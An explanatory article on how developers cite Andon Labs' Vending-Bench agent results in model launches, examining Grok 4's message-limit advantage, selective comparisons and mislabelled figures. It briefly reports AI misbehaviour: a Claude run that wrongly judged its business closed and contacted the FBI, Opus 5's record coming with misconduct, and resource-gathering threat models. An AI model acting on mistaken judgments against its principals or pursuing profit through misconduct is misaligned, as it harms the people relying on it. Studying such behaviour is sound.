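# Agent experiment results as advertising in AI model launches

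## What are these experiments, and how does a result reach a launch?

On July 9, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI introduced its AI model Grok 4 in a livestream that included many benchmark scores, as Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Partway through, two founders of Andon Labs, a small testing company, announced that Grok 4 had ranked first on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending-machine business.

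Vending-Bench is an agent experiment, a test that gives an AI agent an open-ended job, such as keeping a shop, trading shares or playing a long game, and records both the result and the agent's behavior along the way. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, web search or a bank account. Most older benchmarks instead ask a model a list of questions and count the right answers. Some agent experiments take place entirely in software, while others involve real money and real customers. Developers, the companies that build and sell the models, now cite the results of these experiments in their launch material, which includes the livestreams, blog posts, charts and executives' posts that present a new model to the public.

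The evaluator is the group that designs and runs the experiment, and it is a third party if it does not belong to the developer. The setup is everything about the test except the model: the prompt, the tools, the memory, the step limit, and the scoring rule. It includes the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and memory and keeps it going. A run is one complete attempt at the job, and a published score is usually the average of a few runs.

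### Vending-Bench 1

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the two men on the xAI livestream, presented the first version in *Vending-Bench* in February 2025. They wanted to know why nobody had managed to turn models that beat specialists on hard exam questions into dependable digital co-workers. They suspected a lack of long-term coherence, the ability to stick to a sensible plan through a very long task. To isolate that ability, they picked a job in which every step is easy.

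The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. To fill them, the agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the reply overnight, using facts about the company from a web search. An order must name the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later. A second agent stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash in place of a human worker. Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. One tool skips to the next morning, when the agent learns what it has sold.

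The customers are a formula. For each product GPT-4o supplies three numbers, once: a reference price, a base level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which expresses how strongly sales react to price. Backlund and Petersson gave the calculation in words, and Petersson later called it a simple linear model, so its core should amount to this:

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price)

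Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −2. If an agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference, expected sales drop by half. The program then adjusts the result for the day of the week, the month and the weather. It raises the figure if the machine has a good variety of products and lowers it by up to 50% if the variety is excessive. Finally, it adds random noise, rounds the figure, and caps it at what the machine has in stock. Customers in this version don't haggle or complain about the products.

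By design, the model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own history (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while a typical run uses about 25 million. The agent can keep older information in a scratchpad, a store of labeled entries, and a database that it can search by meaning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Backlund said that the models mostly added notes to the scratchpad and almost never reread them. The rest of the scaffold is a simple loop in which the model calls a tool and the program returns the result. If the model writes something without calling a tool, the program sends a stock message telling it to continue its mission. Petersson conceded in the same interview that repeating this message might contribute to some of the breakdowns. This didn't trouble him much, because he thinks a model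 that gets confused by such a message is far from powerful.

A run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The agents did not know about the message limit. Because the limit is on messages rather than days, an agent that uses fewer messages per simulated day gets more days to sell, which later helped Grok 4.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which is the sum of its cash in hand, the cash in the machine, and the wholesale value of its unsold stock. In its most successful run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storage, and the growing unsold stock counted toward its score. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models left the agent with more cash than the $500 it started with, and it was not Sonnet's most successful run.

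### Score, rank and anecdote

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and had one person do the same job for five hours through a chat window. This produced three kinds of statement that launch material uses: scores, ranks and anecdotes. A score is a measured quantity, such as the $2,217.93 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with on average. A rank is a place only among the contestants tested, and Sonnet came first by average net worth. An anecdote is a striking episode from a single run. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and could not stock the machine. It declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee was still charged, wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime.

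The same model produced all of these results under the same setup. Someone promoting the model and someone criticizing it could each pick results that support their case without saying anything false.

Rankings depend on which statistic is used. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, while the human made $844.05, so a table sorted by worst run puts the human first. However, the human had only one attempt, and so only one chance of a bad run. After the paper came out, Andon Labs re-sorted its public leaderboard by worst run, because Petersson thought that how often a model fails badly was more informative.

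Scores mean little unless the reader knows the setup. Backlund and Petersson varied the setup for one small model, GPT-4o mini. It sold far fewer items when it started with $100 instead of $500. Removing the daily fee did not raise its sales, apparently because the agent then tended to wait. Agents with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs replaced the test in November 2025. The new version kept the same starting money and daily fee but added new difficulties. Most of these came from the company's experience running real vending machines in offices, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

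| | Vending-Bench 1 | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2,000 messages, however many days that takes | One simulated year, usually 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Suppliers | Cooperative | Some overcharge or switch the goods after a tempting offer; even honest ones bargain |
| Supply | Orders arrive within days | Deliveries run late and trusted suppliers go out of business |
| Customers | Buy or do not buy | Some also demand costly refunds |
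| Score | Net worth, including unsold stock | Bank balance at the end of the year |

The prompt now tells the agent that it has a year and that only the final bank balance counts. The agent no longer gains by working slowly or gets credit for unsold stock, so dollar figures from the two versions can't be compared. In a companion test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each still gets its own score.

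The runs are very long by the field's standards. On a slide for a May 2026 talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) listed Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the public leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76. The two Claude models are only $245 apart, and Andon Labs lists margins of $2,094 and $1,181 for their scores, so their order carries almost no information. GPT-6 Astra's lead is more solid. It is harder to judge how good these scores are in absolute terms. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That would put GPT-6 Astra at roughly a quarter of skilled human performance,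 though the $63,000 is an estimate and not the result of a person's run.

### Andon Labs, and why it counted the money

Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded the company in 2023 under the name Vectorview, and Backlund joined later as a co-founder, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile on AI Engineer's conference site. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that took the company into its winter 2024 program, lists a staff of eight on its own page, also titled *Andon Labs*. The company's income comes mainly from the developers whose models it ranks. *What happens when AI runs a store*, a spring 2026 article in the newsletter Sources, describes its main business as running safety tests for the leading developers before they release a model.

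Andon Labs has physical vending machines in some of the same companies' offices. It was already doing safety evaluations for Anthropic when Petersson mentioned the vending paper in a meeting and suggested building a real machine. xAI got a machine about two weeks after the Grok 4 livestream, and OpenAI has one too. By late August 2025 there were seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, as Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledges. The company has since moved on to AI-run shops and cafés, as *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes.

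Andon Labs began by building tests for dangerous capabilities, and Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the founders wanted to know whether a model could gather resources over a long period. In many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers, an AI system that acts against human interests first needs money to pay for computing power, services or people's help. The founders considered a list of businesses that might test this and chose vending because it is simple and familiar. A real vending machine also has passers-by, so even a bad manager gets some customers, whereas a new web shop may get none.

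A high score therefore suggests to a business customer that the model can stay on a task and be worth its cost, and it is also a sign to a safety researcher that a capability worth watching has grown. Backlund and Petersson recognized this problem from the start and wrote that developers who tune their models to do well on such a test may advance the ability it is meant to monitor. They went ahead because they thought it would be worse to have no measurement when the ability arrived.

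At the Grok 4 launch, the commercial interpretation of Vending-Bench clearly overshadowed the safety one. In Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a rough machine transcript of the livestream, Petersson says that people should test AI systems in realistic settings as they give them more power, since otherwise "we fly blind." Musk replied with a joke about paying for xAI's chips with a million vending machines. Petersson later said he doubted xAI had realized the test was related to safety, but added that Vending-Bench was not the most safety-focused of his company's evaluations.

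### From a run to a launch chart

The developer first decides whether to give an outside evaluator pre-release access, which lets it test the model before the public can use it. For Grok 4, an xAI presenter said on the livestream that the company had contacted Andon Labs, and Backlund said that his team had received early access to the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. An evaluator without pre-release access can still run its test after the release, but by then the launch material is out. The developer can withhold this access, which gives it some leverage over the evaluator.

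The evaluator writes the prompt, chooses the tools, sets the scoring rule and decides how many attempts each model gets. Petersson said that Andon Labs built the scaffold it had in mind and ran the models without tuning it to favor any of them, and that any bias came from chance. Chance can affect the results considerably with only five runs per model, because one run can end in bankruptcy and the next with several times the starting money. More runs would help, but they are expensive because a single run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output.

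The evaluator also controls its own write-up, including which statistic to present first and which episodes to include. Andon Labs has used that freedom to publish unflattering material. Backlund and Petersson printed long excerpts from the runs that failed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 28, 2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Anthropic's new model behaved better than its predecessors but earned less.

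The developer decides whether to show the result at all, which rivals to put beside it and what to call the number. Petersson guessed that xAI would probably not have invited Andon Labs on stage if Grok had come fourth. The day after the livestream, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, could find no written version of xAI's benchmark results. He could not tell whether they belonged to Grok 4 or to Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive variant that runs several agents in parallel. A written table is easier to check, but it can also mislead. Google's table for the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, which Willison reproduced, lists $5,478.16 on Vending-Bench 2 under the label "Net worth (mean)." The first version of the benchmark scored net worth, but the second counts only the bank balance, so a reader who trusted the label would wrongly think the total included unsold stock. Developers sometimes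 publicize a result without a chart. In spring 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted Andon Labs' result for GPT-5.5 with a jab at Anthropic, as Sources reported.

Journalists then describe the number, often without checking with the evaluator. R&D World credited the Grok 4 test to "Handle Labs" instead of Andon Labs. PPC Land called the evaluator "end labs," a mistake similar to one in the livestream's machine transcript, which suggests that the outlet was working from the broadcast. PPC Land also described the result as "independent verification," which is partly right. Andon Labs ran its own test, but xAI had approached it, given it access to the model and featured it in the livestream.

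Other retellings change the meaning of the score. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* said that Claude Opus 4.6 was the first AI system to "reliably pass the vending machine test," and named researchers at Anthropic among the test's designers. The test has no pass mark, and the original paper's two authors both work for Andon Labs. Coverage can also include details that a chart leaves out. When Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Sherwood News reported the evaluator's explanation that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. In one case, it had paid a supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

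Reference sites also republish results. Epoch AI lists Vending-Bench 2 scores alongside those of other benchmarks, and it takes them from Andon Labs' public leaderboard. When the same figure appears in a launch chart, a news story and Epoch AI's database, all three come from a single measurement based on five runs.

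## What did xAI claim for Grok 4, and what had the test shown?

xAI's headline figure for Grok 4 on Vending-Bench was an average net worth of $4,694.15, more than twice the $2,077.41 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and more than five times the human score of $844.05. These figures are accurate. But Grok 4 also traded for about two and a half times as many simulated days as Opus 4, and most of its lead over Opus 4 comes from those extra days. xAI left this out of its written announcement, although one of Andon Labs' founders had hinted at it on the livestream.

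### The livestream and the written announcement

xAI filled much of the evening with exam scores, but Musk also argued that exams would soon be useless for judging AI models because the models would get every answer right. After that, he said, reality would be the only test left, such as whether a new car drives or a new medicine works. xAI used the vending result to move on to that subject. In Metacast's transcript, a presenter declares "enough of benchmarks," asks what Grok can do in the real world, and introduces Andon Labs as the people who had let it run a business there.

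This introduction was false. Vending-Bench is a benchmark that uses a formula to simulate customers. Petersson corrected the error almost at once, describing the test as "an AI simulation of a business scenario." Backlund then said that Grok had stuck to its strategy for much longer than other models, had been very consistent from run to run, had kept the simulation going for "double the time" and had scored double the net worth.

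Viewers probably took the longer time as a second achievement, alongside the money. Backlund didn't say that an agent with more days has more chances to sell.

Musk's joke about a million vending machines included a figure of $4.7 billion a year, apparently Grok's score multiplied by a million. That score includes the $500 that every agent starts with, and Grok's average run covered 324 days rather than a full year. The two errors nearly cancel out, since Grok's average daily gain, multiplied by 365 days and a million machines, comes to $4.72 billion. Both figures leave out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs does not deduct from the score. The presenter followed the joke with a serious conclusion, that Grok could become the "copilot of the business unit," but a simulated vending machine is weak evidence for that.

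xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), bears the date of the livestream, so either Willison missed it the next day or xAI posted it later. It settles his question about which model xAI had tested, at least for this benchmark. xAI credits the vending result to Grok 4 and separately lists exam results for Grok 4 Heavy.

xAI gave Vending-Bench one sentence, which said that Grok 4 "dominates" the test, with averages of $4,694.15 and 4,569 units sold over five runs, "vastly outpacing" Claude Opus 4 with 1,412 units and "humans" with 344. The plural "humans" is wrong, because Andon Labs had tested only one person. xAI also didn't give the number of days or the rule that ended each run, and it left out Backlund's remark about double the time.

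Press coverage left out the longer running time too. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, correctly called the test a simulation, though he got Andon Labs' name wrong. He reported that Grok had doubled its rivals' net worth and quoted Musk's joke, but he didn't mention how long the test ran. The vending test was a small part of a crowded launch event, and a reporter on deadline had little reason to check its running time. The event also included a visualization of colliding black holes and a World Series forecast that gave the Dodgers a 21.6% chance, as Axios reported.

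### Where the extra days came from

The extra days came from the limit of 2,000 messages per run. An agent that checks its stock, reads its email, writes a long note and consults its helper every day reaches that limit much sooner than one that restocks the machine and then skips ahead.

On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Grok 4 averaged 324 days of trading and Opus 4 averaged 132. If both used their full message allowance, Grok spent about 6 messages on each simulated day and Opus about 15. The table also includes the human and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led in the original paper. The last two columns come from dividing the published averages.

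| | Runs | Average net worth | Gain over the $500 start | Days of trading | Gain per day | Units sold per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 | $4,694.15 | $4,194.15 | 324 | $12.94 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | $2,077.41 | $1,577.41 | 132 | $11.95 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,217.93 | $1,717.93 | 102 | $16.84 | 15.3 |
| Human | 1 | $844.05 | $344.05 | 67 | $5.14 | 5.1 |

Grok 4 and Opus 4 were each given $500, which has to be subtracted to compare how much they earned. This increases Grok's lead, from 2.3 times Opus's net worth to 2.7 times its profit. But Grok also had 2.5 times as many days, so its lead in profit per day was about 8% ($12.94 against $11.95).

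An 8% gap is too small to support a ranking when each model had only five runs. Andon Labs did not present error margins at the launch. It now does for Vending-Bench 2, and going by its figures, the margin on Claude Opus 5's average is 19%. The newer test is different, so this is only a rough guide to how much the older results varied.

The unit sales that xAI chose to print make Grok's lead look larger still. Grok sold 3.2 times as many items as Opus. It sold about 32% more per day, but its daily gain was only 8% higher because it earned less on each item. After the machine's fees, Grok gained about 92 cents per item and Opus about $1.12. Selling many items at a thin margin can be a good strategy, but unit sales alone are a poor measure of how well the business did.

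### Problems with the daily figure

The daily figure is also imperfect because it divides the average gain by the average number of days, which can give a different result from averaging each run's daily gain. Suppose an agent gains $6,000 over 400 days in one run and $1,000 over 200 days in another. Its daily gains are $15 and $5, which average $10. Dividing the average gain of $3,500 by the average length of 300 days gives $11.67, because the longer run counts for more. Without the results of each Grok and Opus run, nobody can tell whether this raises or lowers the 8%.

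Daily profit can be badly misleading, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows. It ranks first in the table at $16.84 a day, although it wrote to the FBI in one of its runs. That figure counts only the 102 days that Backlund and Petersson recorded as the average time before its sales stopped. Including the idle days lowers it to roughly $14, still ahead of Grok. The failed runs hardly reduced the result because they contributed few days of trading and even the worst lost only $24. Daily profit removes the advantage of having more time, but it barely penalizes an agent for breaking down early, which would matter a great deal to a business owner.

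Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok's net worth rose faster at the beginning, leveled off later, and declined somewhat at the end. If Andon Labs had stopped every run at day 132, Grok's lead over Opus would therefore have been larger than 8%, though Backlund did not say how large. If Opus had kept earning $11.95 a day for another 192 days, it would have finished with about $4,370, not far behind Grok, but its earnings might have leveled off too.

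Giving every agent the same number of days avoids most of these difficulties. *AhaBench* (2026) includes a vending test inspired by Andon Labs' simulations that ends on day 365 unless the business fails earlier. Besides final profit, its results include separate earning rates for the first 90 days and the last 90, the largest fall from an earlier peak, and a time-averaged profit:

time-averaged profit = (profit to day 1 + profit to day 2 + … + profit to day 365) ÷ 365

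An agent that earns a steady $10 a day ends the year with $3,650, and its time-averaged profit, the mean of its running total at the end of each day, is $1,830. An agent that earns nothing until it makes $3,650 on the last day has the same final profit but a time-averaged profit of only $10. Figures like these would have shown Grok's fast start and its later slowdown. Andon Labs could have published similar figures in July 2025, since it had daily records for its runs and had plotted them for the models in its first paper.

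### Did Grok deserve credit for its pace?

There is a reasonable case that it did. Andon Labs built the test to find out whether a model can keep doing a job over time, and a vending machine does not need fifteen decisions a day. Backlund said that Grok waited until its stock ran out and then bought more of the products that had sold. Most owners would do the same. He also credited it with thinking for a long time about each action and looking for alternatives when a supplier let it down, where other models tended to stick with the same approach.

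Skipping days does not make money by itself. In the original paper, OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longest, at 222 simulated days, but its average net worth was only $906.86. It went for long stretches without restocking the machine or writing to suppliers, and its sales stopped after 86 days on average. An agent that waits with an empty machine earns nothing and still pays the $2 fee. Grok kept selling while it waited, which most models in the original paper could not do for long.

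Andon Labs hadn't told the models about the message limit, so they had no reason to save messages. Petersson said Grok had realized that it would sell more if it let more time pass, while the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suspected that it had "kind of just lucked into" a pace that suited the rules. Asked how Grok could have worked this out, Backlund suggested that it had aimed to make as much profit as possible in a short time, but said he wasn't sure. That aim would explain a high profit per day better than it would explain a low number of messages.

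The pace also affects Backlund's livestream claim that Grok stuck to its strategy for much longer than its rivals. This was true in simulated days. But all the models had the same message limit, so Grok had no more steps to get through than Opus did, and a model's own steps are surely what make a long task hard to keep track of. His claim therefore rests partly on the same rule as the claim about money.

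On the podcast in August 2025, a month after the launch, Labenz suggested comparing profit per day. Backlund, one of the two founders, said that the difference between the best models was "maybe not as big as it seems" in the table. Petersson, the other founder, said he completely agreed with Labenz. He thought daily profit might be the more interesting signal because the models had not known about the limit, and he suggested adding a column for it to the leaderboard.

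They were right to concede it, since a customer might value an agent that can run a shop with few actions. Backlund noted that Grok used a lot of tokens on each action, so fewer actions did not necessarily mean a lower bill. But most people who hear that one manager made twice as much as another will assume that both had the same amount of time. xAI could have prevented that misunderstanding with a few words about the message limit, which had been in Backlund and Petersson's paper since February.

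### The human score

The $844.05 also comes from that paper. It is the result of one person, who had no prior knowledge of the task and had to work out the rules from the prompt and from what happened in the simulation. The five-hour session covered 67 simulated days, and the person was still making sales at the end. Five hours would leave nine seconds for each of 2,000 messages, so the time limit probably ended the run, not the message limit.

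The person played sensibly, bargaining with suppliers, buying a wide range of products to see what sold, looking up past sales statistics, and noting suppliers' addresses and account numbers. They did not notice that sales were better on certain days of the week, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When Backlund and Petersson asked about the risk of going bankrupt, the person thought it very unlikely, however often they repeated the task. That is plausible, but it is the player's own opinion, and the paper has no second human run to check it against.

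Grok still earned more than the human after adjusting for time. Labenz wrongly estimated that the two were roughly level per day, with Grok making about four times as much money in about five times as many days, and neither founder corrected him. Most of the human's net worth was starting money. The actual gain was $344.05, or $5.14 a day, while Grok gained $12.94 a day, 2.5 times as much. Grok's lead over the human is large on every measure in the table, unlike its lead over Opus 4.

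The comparison with humans is weak because the human baseline was one beginner in a first session. xAI could truthfully have written that Grok earned far more than that person, but "humans" suggests a group, and a reader may well imagine people who know something about the vending business. Andon Labs later estimated $63,000 for a strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2. That is a different test, but the estimate suggests that a person could achieve far more than the beginner's $844.05.

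### First place by which measure?

xAI quoted average net worth, and by that measure Opus 4 was not the runner-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had averaged $2,217.93, as Labenz noticed while reading out the leaderboard. Andon Labs was by then sorting the table by each model's worst run, which put Grok 4 first, Opus 4 second and the human third. xAI's sentence names the same three in the same order, so it may simply have copied the top of the table and printed the averages beside the names. The effect on Grok's lead is small, since it falls from 2.3 times to 2.1 times. But it does mean that xAI took its list of rivals from one ranking and its numbers from another.

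The human placed third because the table was sorted by worst run. By average net worth, o3-mini ($906.86) and Claude Sonnet 4 (about $968) also finished above the human, but each had at least one run that lost money.

At launch, xAI could have claimed first place for Grok 4 on either measure. Petersson said on the podcast that both Grok 4 and Opus 4 had made a profit in all five of their runs and had avoided spectacular failures. He considered this reliability the main difference from earlier models, and it was arguably the most encouraging result for anyone considering using an agent in a business. Backlund had mentioned Grok's consistency on the livestream, but xAI left it out of the written announcement and reported units sold instead.

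By the final table for Vending-Bench 1, different models led on the two measures. Grok 4 still had the highest average, but the worst run by Google's Gemini 3 Pro was better than any other model's worst run. Google and xAI could each truthfully advertise a first place from that table.

### What happened on Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs then changed the test. Grok 4 had been ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first version, but on the new version, Vending-Bench 2, it ended the simulated year with an average of $1,999, compared with $3,839 for Sonnet 4.5.

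The message limit may well partly explain the earlier ranking, since every agent now runs for one year. But Andon Labs changed the suppliers, the customers and the scoring at the same time, so we can't tell from the results which change moved Grok down the ranking. Grok might have lost ground because of the fixed year, because it handled difficult suppliers badly, or both. Separating these causes would require running the old simulation with a fixed number of days, or the new one with the old limit.

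Nobody at xAI or Andon Labs could have known about this reversal on July 9, 2025, because Sonnet 4.5 was not yet out and Andon Labs did not release the new version of the test until November. It would be unfair to call the July claim false based on that later test. But xAI could have learned about the message limit, the number of days and the single human player before the livestream by reading the paper and asking its guests.

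Newer Grok models have done much better on the second version of Vending-Bench. Grok 4.6 averaged $9,047.03, which put it fifth on the leaderboard in September 2026. Later that month Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 over six runs, against $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs called this the first time a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus, which is true only if one leaves out Vending-Bench 1, where Grok 4 beat Opus 4 by $2,617 in July 2025. Andon Labs now lists the first version on its website as "Vending-Bench Deprecated."

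## How have other developers used agent experiments in launches?

After Grok 4, other developers quickly adopted Vending-Bench. They most often list the score as one row in a long benchmark table. Sometimes they make it a headline claim in the text of the announcement and explain what it means for customers. They also tell stories about what a model did in a test, with few or no numbers. A reader can check a score in a table against the evaluator's leaderboard in a minute, but usually needs the records of the run to check a story.

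### Gemini 3 Pro

On November 18, 2025, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro and Andon Labs published Vending-Bench 2, with that model in first place. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, listed Gemini 3 Pro at $5,478.16, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3,838.74, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at $1,473.43, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at $573.64, only $73.64 more than it had started the year with. Google labeled the figures as means but didn't give the number of runs or any measure of how much they varied.

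Google also made the result a headline claim in its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind wrote there that the model topped the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and worked through a full simulated year "without drifting off task." They took this as a sign that Gemini 3 could help people in everyday life, for example by booking local services or organizing an inbox, "all while under your control and guidance."

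The first part describes the result fairly, but the inference from it to everyday life is weaker. Running the simulated business involves a lot of email and many small decisions that depend on earlier ones, so the skills overlap. But the agent in Vending-Bench 2 works alone for a year, with instructions not to expect help. An assistant that sorts someone's inbox has to understand what that person wants and ask when it isn't sure, and a bank balance is a poor measure of either ability.

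The leaderboard was also brand new when Google cited it, so outsiders had had no chance to examine the test, though rival developers had also had little chance to tune their models for it. Google did not emphasize the result in every announcement. *Bringing Gemini 3 to Enterprise* (Tiwary, 2025), which presented the model to business customers that day, opened with its coding, its handling of images and video, and its first place on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between chatbot answers.

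Google's table had no human score, so readers could see that Gemini 3 Pro beat three other models but not whether it ran the business well. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* called the model's score pretty poor next to Andon Labs' $63,000 estimate for a good strategy, of which Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 9%. The article's full headline nevertheless also praised the model's skill at running a vending machine.

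### Claude Opus 4.5

Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Andon Labs had tested it before the release, and it came second with $4,967.06, $511 less than Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic still included the result in the launch post and in the system card, the technical and safety document that a developer publishes with a model.

In the system card, Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's earnings only with those of its own older model, Sonnet 4.5. It reported that Opus 4.5 earned 29% more, but not that a Gemini model had done better the week before. This looks like selective citation, which means quoting an experiment's favorable results and leaving out the others, but it may reflect habit more than a wish to hide second place. On MCP Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, Anthropic claimed a record for Opus 4.5 and still printed only Sonnet 4.5's score beside it. In a section on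 web browsing, it listed two systems that had beaten Opus 4.5.

The gap was also small, at about 10% of Opus 4.5's score. The margins that Andon Labs now lists for its ten best models range from 5% to 19% of their scores, so a different handful of runs might have reversed the order. Google's claim to first place was accurate but should have included that caveat, just as Anthropic's section should have named the leader.

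Anthropic was more open about the setup. It said that Opus 4.5 ran at the "high" effort level with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning per turn, and that a Claude feature for trimming old context was off. It also pointed out that the test is purely simulated, unlike Project Vend, its experiment with a real vending machine. xAI's presenter had blurred this distinction at the Grok 4 launch.

But the section doesn't give the number of runs or the spread, even though Anthropic reported five-trial averages for several exams in the same document and added 95% confidence intervals to a chart on reading biology figures. According to a general note in Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, all results except those from two coding tests are averages of five trials with a 64,000-token thinking budget. Five trials matches Andon Labs' usual practice, but the thinking budget is about eight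 times the one in the system card, so anyone who relied on the note would have had the wrong setup in mind.

### Later launches

Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026 with $8,017.59. Anthropic again gave the benchmark its own section in the system card, and it included long-term coherence among the abilities it charted in the launch post. This time the comparison was with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored $5,478. Inc., citing Anthropic and Andon Labs, reported that Opus 4.6 had beaten that score by nearly 38%, but the correct figure is 46%.

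Anthropic did not include Gemini 3 Pro in its comparison until Claude had overtaken it. There is an innocent explanation, since a company that breaks a record naturally mentions the old one. Even so, someone who followed the test only through Anthropic's announcements would not have learned Gemini's score until the day Claude passed it.

That month, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced that its GLM-5 ranked first on Vending-Bench 2 among open-source models, which anyone can download, with a balance of $4,432. That was well behind Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Advertisers have long narrowed comparisons to a category they can win, but this category matters to customers who want to run a model on their own machines. Z.ai also said the score approached that of Claude Opus 4.5, so readers could tell that at least one closed model was ahead.

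By spring, Anthropic was also using Andon Labs' work in its safety reporting. According to Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode with Andon Labs' founders, the company was the only outside evaluator with its own section in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In May, Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor, and Andon Labs reported that it also did worse on the Arena version and on a third, unrelated test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 described poor robustness against adversarial agents, which would help explain the drop, since many suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 try to cheat.

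Claude Opus 5 is the clearest example of a developer doing little to promote a strong result. The text of Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, covers results on business automation, computer use and novel puzzles but doesn't mention Vending-Bench. The system card is dated July 24, 2026. On August 3, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model had set a record with an average balance of $11,182.

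Timing may be the whole explanation, since a launch post can't easily cite a result that comes out afterward. Anthropic may also have been reluctant to advertise a record that came with misconduct. Both may be true, and neither document settles the matter. TechRepublic made a small error in describing the simulated year as competitive, since the $11,182 comes from the version in which each model runs its business alone.

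### Gemini 4 and the current standings

Google returned to first place in late 2026 with Gemini 4 Carbon, one of several models in its Gemini 4 family. In its tables, Google DeepMind lists Carbon at $16,484 and the smaller-scoring Argon and Hydrogen at $13,718 and $14,549. These are the ten highest averages in those tables and in the results that Andon Labs published in September:

| Model | Average balance | Published by | Runs and margin |
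|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | Google | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Andon Labs | 5 runs, ± $1,074 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $14,549 | Google | Not given |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs | 6 runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $13,718 | Google | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs | 5 runs, ± $2,094 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $11,165 | Google | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Andon Labs | 5 runs, ± $1,181 |
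| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs | 6 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Andon Labs | 5 runs, ± $1,338 |

Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is $969, which is less than the margin of error on Astra's score alone. These figures therefore don't establish that Carbon is better at running the shop, though it may well be. Since Gemini 3 Pro, Google has corrected the score's label from net worth to bank balance, but it has also dropped the word "mean," so the label no longer shows that the figure is an average.

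The choice of rivals also affects how large a model's lead looks. Google compared Hydrogen with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Hydrogen leads the better of them by $3,384. Its lead over GPT-6 Sol, which is not in that table, is only $121. Carbon's table includes two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 with $9,235 and Fable 5.1 with $5,422, and Carbon leads the better of them by $7,249. The older Opus 5 had earned $11,182, so Carbon's lead over Anthropic's best vending result is about $5,300.

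Google's choice of rivals is defensible because each table uses the same set across many benchmarks, and picking new rivals for every row would give Google far more room to make its models look good. Opus 5.5 was also newer than Opus 5. But the vending row is misleading when someone reads it on its own as a ranking of the whole field.

A third table, for Gemini 4 Neon, has no Vending-Bench row. Neon may have done badly, or the result may not have been ready, but readers can't tell which from the table.

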